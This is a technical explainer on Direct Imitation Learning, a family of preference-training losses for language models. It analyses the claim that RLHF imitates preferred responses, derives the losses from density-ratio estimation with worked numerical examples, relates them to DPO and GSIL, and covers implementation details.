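# Direct Imitation Learning (DIL): treating RLHF as imitation of preferred responses

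## The argument that RLHF imitates preferred responses

Direct Imitation Learning (DIL) is a family of loss functions for training language models on human preferences. Each training example contains two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) proposed DIL in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, presented that April at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

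The usual way to train on such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model tries out answers and learns to produce those that a second model scores highly. Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF implicitly imitates the distribution from which the preferred answers come. If so, a trainer could drop the scoring model and the trial-and-error loop and train the model to match that distribution directly. The DIL losses are meant to do this. Most of the argument is exact algebra, but one step is an approximation that changes the result of training.

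### Preference pairs and how models train on them

A language model, called a policy in this context, assigns a probability $\pi(y|x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ (w for "winner") and a rejected response $y_l$. The chosen distribution $\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y|x)$ gives the probability that a chosen response to $x$ in the dataset is $y$.

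The simplest thing to do with such data is to ignore the losers and train on the winners as examples to copy. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and its loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y_w|x)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Up to a constant, this loss equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{chosen}}\|\pi_\theta)$, a measure of the gap between two distributions that reaches zero only when they match. The order of the arguments matters. The version above, the forward KL, averages over responses from the target, so it grows large when the model gives little probability to something the target often produces. The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{chosen}})$, averages over the model's own responses and grows large when the model often produces something the target rarely does.

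RLHF takes two steps. The first fits a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, which gives each response a score. Trainers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that one response beats another is the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ of the difference between their rewards. Maximum likelihood then gives the loss

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))].$$

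The second step trains the policy by reinforcement learning to earn high reward without straying far from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model from which training starts:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r_\phi(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of leaving the reference. A small $\beta$ allows large changes.

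The best possible policy for this second step has a closed form: take the reference probability of each response, multiply by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) exploits this by running the formula backwards. If the best policy determines the reward, one can write the reward in terms of the policy and substitute it into the reward loss:

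$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log \sigma(\beta f(x,y_w) - \beta f(x,y_l))], \qquad f(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

DPO therefore trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It is a special case of the DIL framework.

### From copying winners to the reward loss

Xiao and colleagues begin with a policy that no one would deploy. It is an energy-based policy, one that builds its probabilities from the exponential of a score:

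$$\pi_\phi(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r_\phi(x,y))}{Z_\phi(x)}, \qquad Z_\phi(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r_\phi(x,y)).$$

At this stage $r_\phi$ is just a function to learn, with no human judgement built into it. The natural way to make $\pi_\phi$ imitate the winners is the SFT recipe, which imitation-learning researchers know as behaviour cloning: minimize the forward KL from the chosen distribution to $\pi_\phi$. The reference probability of the winner does not depend on $\phi$ and drops out, which leaves

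$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-r_\phi(x,y_w) + \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r_\phi(x,y))\Big].$$

Lowering the first term raises the scores of preferred responses. The second term holds down the scores of responses the reference policy is likely to produce. Without it, the scores could rise without limit.

The sum runs over every possible response, which puts it out of reach of any computer. So for each pair the authors replace the reference distribution with one that puts probability one half on $y_w$ and one half on $y_l$. The bracket becomes

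$$-r_\phi(x,y_w) + \log\tfrac{1}{2}\big(e^{r_\phi(x,y_w)} + e^{r_\phi(x,y_l)}\big) = -\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)) - \log 2,$$

and apart from the constant this is the Bradley-Terry reward loss. The derivation used no theory of how people compare answers. It started from copying the winners, and the loser came in only as a stand-in for everything else the reference policy might have written.

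The reinforcement learning step then has a job to do. Sampling from $\pi_\phi$ directly would require the impossible sum $Z_\phi$, so the authors distil it into an ordinary language model $\pi_\theta$ by minimizing the reverse KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r_\phi(x,y)] + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log Z_\phi(x).$$

The last term does not depend on $\theta$. The other two terms together are the negative of the RLHF objective at $\beta = 1$. The same algebra works for any other $\beta$ if the target contains $\exp(r/\beta)$ instead of $\exp(r)$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact proof of this general case.

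Proposition 4.1 of the DIL paper joins the two halves. RLHF with $\beta = 1$, it states, amounts to the nested problem

$$\min_\theta \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_\phi^*) \quad\text{where}\quad \pi_\phi^* = \arg\min_{\pi_\phi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{chosen}}\|\pi_\phi),$$

and at the solution all three distributions coincide: chosen, energy-based and final.

SFT on the chosen responses also has the chosen distribution as its ideal end point, yet it does worse than RLHF in practice. According to the DIL paper, the two methods share an optimum only with full data coverage and unlimited computation. Without these, the direction of the KL divergence affects what the model learns. SFT minimizes forward KL, which is mass-covering and makes the model spread probability over everything in the data, including the long tail of mediocre answers. RLHF minimizes reverse KL, which is mode-seeking and makes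 the model concentrate on a few high-reward regions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) draws the same contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning.

### Two responses, worked through

A small example is enough to test this. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy produces each half of the time, and annotators prefer A to B in 80% of comparisons. Each entry in the dataset contains two responses drawn independently from the reference policy and an annotator's preference between them. Pairs of identical responses are kept.

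A quarter of the pairs are then A against A, a quarter are B against B, and half are mixed. A is chosen in all of the A-against-A pairs and 80% of the mixed pairs, so its probability under the chosen distribution is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 65%.

RLHF gives a different result. A reward model that fits these comparisons must give A odds of 4 to 1 over B, which is a reward gap of log 4, or about 1.39. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of 1 to 1 by 4 and produces A 80% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting in practice, it multiplies them by $4^{10}$, or about a million, and almost never produces B.

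So even at $\beta = 1$, the one value Proposition 4.1 covers, the policy does not match the chosen distribution, because of the two-response substitution. Taken together, the two responses in a pair are fair draws from the reference policy, so the average of their exponentiated rewards is an unbiased estimate of $Z_\phi$. But the loss contains $\log Z_\phi$, and the logarithm of a two-sample average underestimates it on average. The underestimate grows as the rewards spread apart, so minimizing the approximate loss favours a wider spread than minimizing the exact forward KL does. In the example, the exact fit would give a reward gap of log(65/35), about 0.62, and reproduce the 65%, while the Bradley-Terry loss gives a gap of 1.39.

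Dropping the identical pairs hides the problem here only because the reference policy produces A and B equally often. Every remaining pair is mixed and A wins 80% of them, so the chosen distribution matches RLHF at $\beta = 1$. If the reference produces A only 10% of the time, the chosen distribution without identical pairs still gives A 80%, while RLHF at $\beta = 1$ gives it 31%.

The example also weakens the explanation that SFT does worse because it is mass-covering while RLHF is mode-seeking. Even with unlimited data, perfect optimization and a policy that can represent any distribution over A and B, SFT on the winners yields 65%, while RLHF yields 80% or nearly 100%. The methods' different targets are enough to explain this gap, although mass-covering and mode-seeking may well widen it in a real model that cannot fit its target exactly. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed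 to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by another route. It shows that the familiar intuition about the two directions of KL does not carry over neatly to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty together determine the target.

### A ceiling on imitation

The gap between 65% and 80% is mild because A was already common. For a rare, excellent response it becomes enormous. When both responses come independently from the reference policy, the chosen distribution is

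$$\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y|x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\cdot 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))].$$

The sigmoid never exceeds one, so the chosen distribution can at most double the reference probability of any response. The factor is two because a response can be chosen only if it is one of the two sampled for the pair. For example, if the reference policy produces a response 1% of the time and that response beats every alternative in 99% of comparisons, it makes up just under 2% of the chosen responses. RLHF at $\beta = 1$ raises its probability to 50%, and a smaller $\beta$ raises it further.

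Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, derive the general formula for winners among $K$ independent draws. Their motivating case was an image generator that shows a user four pictures to choose from. A response's share of the winners can be at most $K$ times its starting probability. In the A/B example, four draws instead of two would raise A's share from 65% to about 74%. As $K$ grows without limit, the share approaches 80%, the RLHF optimum at $\beta = 1$.

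Ferbach and colleagues also study a model that trains repeatedly on its own preferred responses, with new samples each round. In the limit of large $K$, $t$ rounds match RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$, so ten rounds of pure imitation match RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$. The most favourable reading of the claim that RLHF imitates is probably that it can be equivalent to repeated imitation of a target that improves each round. A single pass over a fixed set of pairs cannot achieve this equivalence.

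### When the identity does hold

There is a way of drawing pairs that makes Proposition 4.1 exactly true. Let the chosen response come from the chosen distribution and let the rejected one come from the reference policy, independently of the chosen one. For any two responses $y$ and $y'$, the odds that $y$ appears as the winner and $y'$ as the loser, and not the other way round, are then

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)}{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y'|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

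The Bradley-Terry loss fits reward differences to the logarithm of these odds, so the fitted reward is $\log(\pi_{\text{chosen}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant. Multiplying the reference policy by the exponential of this reward and normalizing gives the chosen distribution. For example, suppose A makes up 65% of the winners and 50% of the losers, and B makes up the rest. Then A wins 65% of the pairs that contain both responses, and RLHF at $\beta = 1$ yields a policy that produces A 65% of the time.

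Ordinary preference data do not meet this requirement. The loser is whichever response the annotator rejected, so it depends on the winner, and good responses are under-represented among the losers. In the original example, only 35% of the rejected responses are A, while the identity requires 50%. The value of $\beta$ also matters. Even if the losers were independent of the winners, RLHF at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise the 65 to 35 odds to the 10th power and give A a probability of 99.8%.

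### Other readings of RLHF

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) had already made the second half of the argument in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They treat the reference policy as a prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as evidence about which responses are good. The best policy is the posterior, and the reinforcement learning step approximates it by minimizing a reverse KL. In the A/B example, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the evidence at $\beta = 1$ is 4 to 1. Setting $\beta = 0.1$ is equivalent to observing that evidence ten times. Without the KL penalty, the ideal policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, and Korbak and colleagues conclude that the divergence accounts for the method's success more than the reward maximization does.

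They take the reward model as given, however. The new part of the DIL argument is its account of where the reward comes from, and that is where the approximation enters. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, had offered a different account of the same step. Suppose each annotator carries an implicit preference distribution and picks between two responses in proportion to their probabilities under it. Fitting the reward then recovers that distribution, since $\exp(r)$ becomes proportional to it. The result is exact for any way of drawing pairs that can produce every combination, which means the recovered distribution does not depend on the reference policy at all. The chosen distribution does depend on it, and so does the RLHF optimum. Changing the reference policy pulls the three apart:

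| Probability of A | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen distribution, identical pairs kept | 65% | 15% |
| Annotators' implicit distribution | 80% | 80% |
| RLHF optimum, $\beta = 1$ | 80% | 31% |
| RLHF optimum, $\beta = 0.1$ | almost 100% | almost 100% |

On this reading, the imitator is the reward model, which copies the annotators' preferences. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) similarly assumes that an ideal language model underlies people's preferences, and finds that standard RLHF is not guaranteed to converge to that model, however much data it gets. It proposes adding an entropy term to the objective to fix this.

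An older objection is that RLHF has a different aim from imitation learning. Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of imitation learning closest to RLHF, infers a reward from expert demonstrations and trains a policy on it, but still aims to match the expert. People turned to comparisons for tasks they could judge but not demonstrate well, hoping the trained system would do better than any example they could supply. The doubling limit quantifies what such a system would lose by copying the preferred responses.

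*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the DIL argument. It also describes RLHF as a forward-KL fit followed by a reverse-KL projection, and a later version cites the DIL paper as concurrent work with a similar picture. Its forward KL compares predicted and observed labels for which of two given responses wins. This does not involve the distribution of winning responses, so it needs no two-response substitution. The paper uses this forward KL to prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same solution, provided the reward model and the policy can express the same set of functions, the best policy lies within that set, and optimization is exact.

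In practice, online DPO did better than offline DPO when Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss throughout, so only the data differed. Offline DPO learned from the fixed human-labelled pairs. Online DPO sampled 25 new summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on those same pairs, and learned from the best and the worst. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o judged the offline model's summaries better than human-written ones 49.7% of the time, and the online model's 56.1% of the time. A second pass over the fixed pairs raised the offline figure only to 52.2%.

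They favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can then learn a simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning restricts the search to policies that score well under that rule. Consistent with this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy identified good summaries about as well as one of the same size. Their tests supported the hypothesis but did not prove it, and the experiments covered only summarization with small models. But since both arms used the same loss, the gap cannot be due to a difference between forward and reverse KL losses. And if the benefit does come from scoring fresh samples with a simple reward model, training only on fixed pairs will not provide it, whether the loss is DPO or one of the DIL family.

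## Deriving the DIL losses from density-ratio estimation

If RLHF imitates the chosen distribution implicitly, the obvious next move is to imitate it on purpose. Xiao and colleagues state the goal as a reverse KL:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{chosen}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y|x)}\Big].$$

The denominator is hard to evaluate because it requires the probability that the chosen distribution gives to the model's own responses, and the dataset contains only samples from that distribution. Older imitation-learning methods handled this with adversarial training, which trains a second network to distinguish the model's output from the expert's and trains the model to make the two indistinguishable. Xiao and colleagues consider that too complex and unstable for large models. They instead use a density ratio, the probability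 of a response under one distribution divided by its probability under another, which can be estimated from samples without knowing either distribution.

### Imitation as a reward problem

Adding and subtracting $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ inside the expectation turns the goal into

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\log r^*(x,y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad r^*(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

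This is the RLHF objective at $\beta = 1$, with the log density ratio as the reward, derived without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. A response gets a high reward if it appears among the chosen responses more often than the reference policy would produce it. In the A/B example, the reference gives each response 50% and the chosen distribution gives A 65%, so the ratios are 1.3 for A and 0.7 for B. The rewards are the logarithms of these ratios, about 0.26 and −0.36.

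DIL estimates the ratio of the two distributions directly. Estimating each distribution separately and then dividing works badly for text, because the errors in the two estimates compound.

### Bregman divergence

To fit an estimate $r$ to the true ratio $r^*$, one needs a measure of how wrong $r$ is. A Bregman divergence supplies one from any strictly convex function $h$, roughly a smooth curve that always bends upward. Draw the tangent to the curve at $r$, follow it to $r^*$, and measure how far the curve lies above it:

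$$B_h(r^*\|r) = h(r^*) - h(r) - h'(r)(r^* - r).$$

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae et al., 2025) describes this as the error of a linear approximation. It is zero when $r = r^*$ and positive otherwise. With $h(r) = (r-1)^2/2$, it is half the squared error, so estimating response A's ratio as 1 when it is actually 1.3 gives 0.045.

The formula contains the unknown $r^*$, but averaging over the reference policy gets rid of it. The term $h(r^*)$ does not depend on the estimate and drops out. The only other place where $r^*$ appears is the product $h'(r)\,r^*$, and multiplying $r^*$ by the reference probability gives the chosen probability. What remains, up to a constant, is

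$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[h'(r)\,r - h(r)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{chosen}}}\big[h'(r)\big].$$

Both terms are averages over samples, so a trainer can minimize this expression using responses from the reference policy and chosen responses, without knowing the true density ratio.

Xiao and colleagues use three standard choices of $h$. Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) is the squared error just described, and they make it their default. Unnormalized KL (UKL) extends the KL divergence to quantities that need not sum to one. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is ordinary logistic regression, which here learns to tell chosen responses from reference ones. Writing the ratio as $r = e^f$ gives these losses:

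| Loss | $h(r)$ | Term for chosen responses | Term for reference responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSIF | $(r-1)^2/2$ | $-e^f$ | $\tfrac12 e^{2f}$ |
| UKL | $r\log r - r$ | $-f$ | $e^f$ |
| BCE | $r\log r - (1+r)\log(1+r)$ | $\log(1+e^{-f})$ | $\log(1+e^f)$ |

(The appendix of the DIL paper prints a slightly different $h$ for BCE, with $\log r$ in place of $r\log r$. The version in the table is the one that produces the stated loss.)

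### Putting the policy in place of the estimator

At this point the recipe still has two stages: fit a ratio, then run reinforcement learning with its logarithm as the reward. The authors merge them with the trick behind DPO. In the closed form for the best policy, the exponential of the reward is now $r^*$ itself. With $Z$ for the normalizing sum, or partition function, this gives

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,r^*(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \sum_y \pi_{\text{chosen}}(y|x) = 1.$$

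In DPO the corresponding sum is unknown, and it cancels only because the loss depends on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so DPO needs comparisons. With $Z = 1$ there is nothing to cancel, and a loss can treat the two responses separately. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this separate treatment affects training.

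The formula also gives $\log r^* = \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. So instead of a separate network for the ratio, one can use $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the $f$ in the table becomes the log-ratio from DPO. For LSIF, with rejected responses standing in for reference samples, the result is

$$L_{\text{DIL}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} + \frac12\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)^2\Big].$$

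There is no reward model, no sampling during training and no $\beta$ to tune.

Xiao and colleagues write that this procedure minimizes the reverse KL to the chosen distribution. Even with true reference samples, that holds only for the end point. Each loss then has the chosen distribution as its minimizer, and so does the reverse KL, but away from the minimum they are different functions. UKL makes the point most sharply. If its second term really averages over reference samples, then

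$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x) = 1$$

whatever the policy does, provided the reference gives every response some probability. A constant teaches the model nothing. The remaining term is $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$ plus another constant, which is the SFT loss, a *forward* KL. LSIF does not give a reverse KL either: it minimizes half the squared gap between $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$, weighted by $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. So the derivation does not hand its losses the mode-seeking behaviour that motivated it.

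In practice, UKL differs from SFT because it adds a penalty on the rejected response, $\pi_\theta(y_l|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)$, to the SFT loss on the chosen one. In expectation, this difference arises entirely from using rejected responses where the derivation calls for reference samples.

### Rejected responses as stand-ins

In a short passage, the DIL paper treats the rejected responses as samples from the reference policy and calls this approximation acceptable. It notes that one could also use the chosen and rejected responses together. The authors prefer to use only the rejected ones because they want to lower the likelihood of those responses, and they report that this works well empirically. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which extends DIL to agents that act over many turns, explicitly lists the approximation as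 an assumption when it restates the loss.

The assumption is poor even in the most favorable case, where both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, because the annotator has removed the better one. In the A/B example, A makes up 35% of the rejected responses, not 50%.

The effect on the loss is easy to work out. Let $p$ be the trained policy's probability of A, so that the ratios are $2p$ for A and $2(1-p)$ for B. With true reference samples, the LSIF loss is

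$$-0.65\cdot 2p - 0.35\cdot 2(1-p) + \tfrac12\big[0.5\cdot 4p^2 + 0.5\cdot 4(1-p)^2\big].$$

Its derivative is $4p - 2.6$, which is zero at $p = 0.65$. UKL and BCE are also minimized there, so minimizing any of the three losses gives the chosen distribution.

If we replace the two weights of 0.5 in the bracket with the rejected shares, 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B, the derivative becomes $4p - 3.2$ and the minimum moves to 80%. The same replacement puts the minimum at about 76% for UKL and 75% for BCE.

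So the losses miss their stated target, and they miss it in the direction of RLHF. The default loss lands exactly on the RLHF answer at $\beta = 1$. Round numbers are not the reason: when only two responses exist and pairs are independent draws from the reference, the algebra gives the same match for any reference policy and any win rate. The other two losses fall between the chosen distribution and RLHF, sometimes a long way from either:

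| Probability of A | Reference 50%, A wins 80% | Reference 10%, A wins 80% | Reference 1%, A wins 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen distribution (stated target) | 65% | 15% | 2% |
| BCE with rejected responses | 75% | 25% | 8% |
| UKL with rejected responses | 76% | 27% | 13% |
| LSIF with rejected responses | 80% | 31% | 50% |
| RLHF, $\beta = 1$ | 80% | 31% | 50% |

The last column again shows the rare, excellent response. A faithful imitator of the winners could at most double that response's probability. The substitution removes this limit, which may be the best argument for it, though the paper gives a different one.

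The three losses disagree because the policy cannot reach the ratios that would minimise them. With rejected responses in the second term, the ideal ratio for each response is its share of the winners divided by its share of the losers. For A that is 65/35, or 1.86, and for B it is 35/65, or 0.54. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 93% for A and 27% for B, a total of about 1.20. A language model's probabilities must sum to one, so the policy cannot match both ratios, and each $h$ weighs the mismatch differently. With pairs of this kind, the ideal total exceeds one whenever some responses win more often than others, so the result $Z = 1$, which justified these losses, no longer holds.

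The exact match between LSIF and RLHF is fragile. Take three responses with Bradley-Terry strengths of 4, 2 and 1, so that the first beats the second two times in three, and a reference policy that produces each equally often. The match is now only close:

| | Strength 4 | Strength 2 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen distribution | 43.7% | 33.3% | 23.0% |
| LSIF with rejected responses | 57.0% | 28.9% | 14.1% |
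| RLHF, $\beta = 1$ | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% |

It also depends on keeping pairs of identical responses. Without them, LSIF pushes A to 100% in the original A/B example, while RLHF stays at 80%. Real datasets can be further from the assumption than any of these examples. In UltraFeedback, which Xiao and colleagues use for their main benchmarks, the responses come from various other models, so neither response in a pair is sampled from the reference policy.

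For pairs that do come from the reference policy, pooling winners and losers in equal parts, which the DIL authors passed over, would have worked. A's share of the pool is then (65% + 35%)/2 = 50%, the same as under the reference policy, and all three losses return 65%. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) and *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) both build methods on this idea of the reference as a mixture of preferred and unpreferred responses. Setting the preferred share to zero in the second paper's loss yields the BCE version of DIL, which amounts to assuming that the reference policy produces only losers.

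### DPO as a special case

DPO enters the framework through another way of estimating a density ratio, contrastive predictive coding (CPC). The estimator sees one response from the chosen distribution and one from the reference policy and must pick out the chosen one. It gives each response a score $g$, and its loss is

$$L_{\text{CPC}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{\exp(g(x,y_w)/\beta)}{\exp(g(x,y_w)/\beta) + \exp(g(x,y_l)/\beta)}\Big].$$

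The best possible score satisfies

$$g^*(x,y)/\beta = \log r^*(x,y) - \log c(x).$$

The unknown $c(x)$ appears because adding the same number to both scores leaves the loss unchanged. It cancels for the same reason. Replacing $\log r^*$ with the policy's log-ratio $f$, as before, gives

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(f(x,y_w) - f(x,y_l))\big].$$

This is the DPO loss at $\beta = 1$. The DIL paper gives the general version, with $\beta$ in front of each log-ratio, but the substitution as written does not produce it, because the $\beta$ in the CPC loss only rescales the scores and is eliminated along with $g$.

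A different $\beta$ means a different target. If the loss contains $\beta f$, then at the optimum $\beta f$ equals $\log r^*$ plus a constant, so

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big)^{1/\beta}.$$

Kim and colleagues derive the same exponent for DPO on ordinary preference data, but there it applies to the odds that one response beats the other instead of the density ratio. A $\beta$ below one therefore sharpens the chosen distribution instead of copying it. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, which is why 65% became 99.8% in the earlier example with independent losers. Xiao and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for their DPO baseline, so its target distribution was far more concentrated than the chosen distribution.

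The CPC argument also assumes that the rejected response is a reference sample. On ordinary preference pairs, DPO at $\beta = 1$ gives A a probability of 80%, the same as LSIF. So "DPO is a special case of DIL" fairly describes how the two losses are built, but with real preference data neither is minimized by the chosen distribution.

### The precursor: GSIL

The same group had already used this family of losses in a setting where the reference assumption holds. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, introduced generalized self-imitation learning (GSIL), which needs good example responses but no rejected ones. The model generates the second set of responses itself, so they are true samples from the policy in the denominator of the ratio, and the density-ratio argument needs no substitution. The derivation is otherwise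 almost the same and includes the remark that the partition function equals one. The losses include LSIF, UKL (called KLIEP) and BCE (called logistic), along with three other classification losses.

GSIL has two settings that DIL dropped. One, $\beta$, multiplies the log-ratio, and the other, $\gamma$, gives extra weight to the demonstrations. A small $\beta$ usually helped, which is hard to reconcile with pure imitation because a $\beta$ below one sharpens the target for the logistic loss, as it does for DPO.

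The GSIL paper's most informative comparison is with self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which applies the DPO loss to the same kind of data, with a demonstration as the winner and the model's own response as the loser. Both methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and used the chosen responses in UltraFeedback as demonstrations. GSIL with the logistic loss scored 31.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 36.6% on the coding benchmark HumanEval, compared with 28.6% and 31.7% for SPIN. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap to the likelihood of the demonstrations, which fell during training with SPIN but not with GSIL. Repeating GSIL with fresh samples from the latest model raised the HumanEval score to 42.2% by the third round, while the GSM8K score fell to 30.5%.

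## Training with DIL and choosing among related losses

In code, DIL is a small change to DPO. Both methods start from an SFT model, keep one copy frozen as the reference policy and train another copy on the preference pairs. Each update takes four steps:

1. Run the chosen and rejected responses through both models and add up the log-probabilities of each response's tokens. That gives four numbers per pair.
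2. For each response, subtract the reference's number from the trained policy's. The result is the log-ratio $f$.
3. Put the two log-ratios into the loss and average over the batch.
4. Adjust the trained policy's weights by gradient descent to lower that average.

The reference never changes, so a trainer can compute its half of the numbers once and store them.

Suppose the trained policy and the reference give the chosen response log-probabilities of −180 and −182, and the rejected response −150 and −149, respectively. The log-ratios are then 2 and −1, and the ratios are 7.39 and 0.37. The LSIF loss is −7.39 + ½ × 0.37² = −7.32, the UKL loss is −1.63 and the BCE loss is 0.44. Before the first update, the two models are identical and every log-ratio is zero, so the three losses must start at −0.5, 1 and 1.39, which is a useful check on an implementation.

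Xiao and colleagues trained for one epoch (a single pass over the data) in batches of 128 on four A100 GPUs, and searched learning rates from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$. The loss formula has no hyperparameters, as they point out, but a trainer still has to choose the learning rate, which of the three losses to use, and whether to normalize by length.

The learning rate and the number of epochs also matter more than is apparent from the formula. In the A/B example, the losses had a sensible minimum because A appeared among both the winners and the losers, but a 200-token response almost never appears more than once. If a chosen response never appears as a rejected one, all three losses keep falling as its probability rises, and a flexible enough policy would end up producing nothing else for that prompt. DPO has the same problem. In practice, a low learning rate and early stopping prevent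 this, so they partly serve the same purpose as $\beta$ in RLHF.

### Length normalization

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so small changes compound. If the trained policy raises the log-probability of each token in a 200-token response by 0.05 on average, the log-ratio is 10 and the ratio is about 22,000. LSIF squares the ratio for rejected responses, so a single pair can dominate the batch.

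An appendix to the DIL paper addresses this with length normalization, which divides the log-ratio by the number of tokens. In the example, the log-ratio becomes 0.05 and the ratio 1.05. Training is much more stable, but 1.05 is the geometric mean of the per-token ratios and no longer the density ratio the theory uses. Suppose a 200-token response is 1.3 times as common among the chosen responses as under the reference policy. To bring the *normalized* ratio to 1.3, the policy would have to multiply the response's probability under the reference policy by $1.3^{200}$, or about $6\times10^{22}$.

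Dividing $f$ by the response length is the same as multiplying it by a $\beta$ of one over the length, which is 0.005 for a 200-token response and 0.02 for a 50-token one. Length normalization therefore brings back the $\beta$ that DIL had removed, with a value that depends on the length of each response.

Normalizing the log-ratios also makes the choice among the three losses matter less. While the normalized log-ratios stay near zero, each loss is close to a constant plus a multiple of the same quantity, the rejected log-ratio minus the chosen one. The paper doesn't make clear exactly what its training code computes, which matters because the algorithms with and without normalization are quite different.

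### How hard each loss pushes

On any one pair, all these losses combine the same two updates to the model, one that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and one that lowers that of the rejected response. Chen and colleagues show that the losses differ only in the weights they put on the two. The table gives the formulas for these weights for unnormalized log-ratios, with $f_w$ for the chosen response and $f_l$ for the rejected one, and their values at two points. Each cell in the last two columns lists the chosen weight first.

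| Loss | Chosen weight | Rejected weight | $f_w = 0.5$, $f_l = -0.5$ | $f_w = -2$, $f_l = -3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSIF | $e^{f_w}$ | $e^{2f_l}$ | 1.65, 0.37 | 0.14, 0.002 |
| UKL | $1$ | $e^{f_l}$ | 1, 0.61 | 1, 0.05 |
| BCE | $\sigma(-f_w)$ | $\sigma(f_l)$ | 0.38, 0.38 | 0.88, 0.05 |
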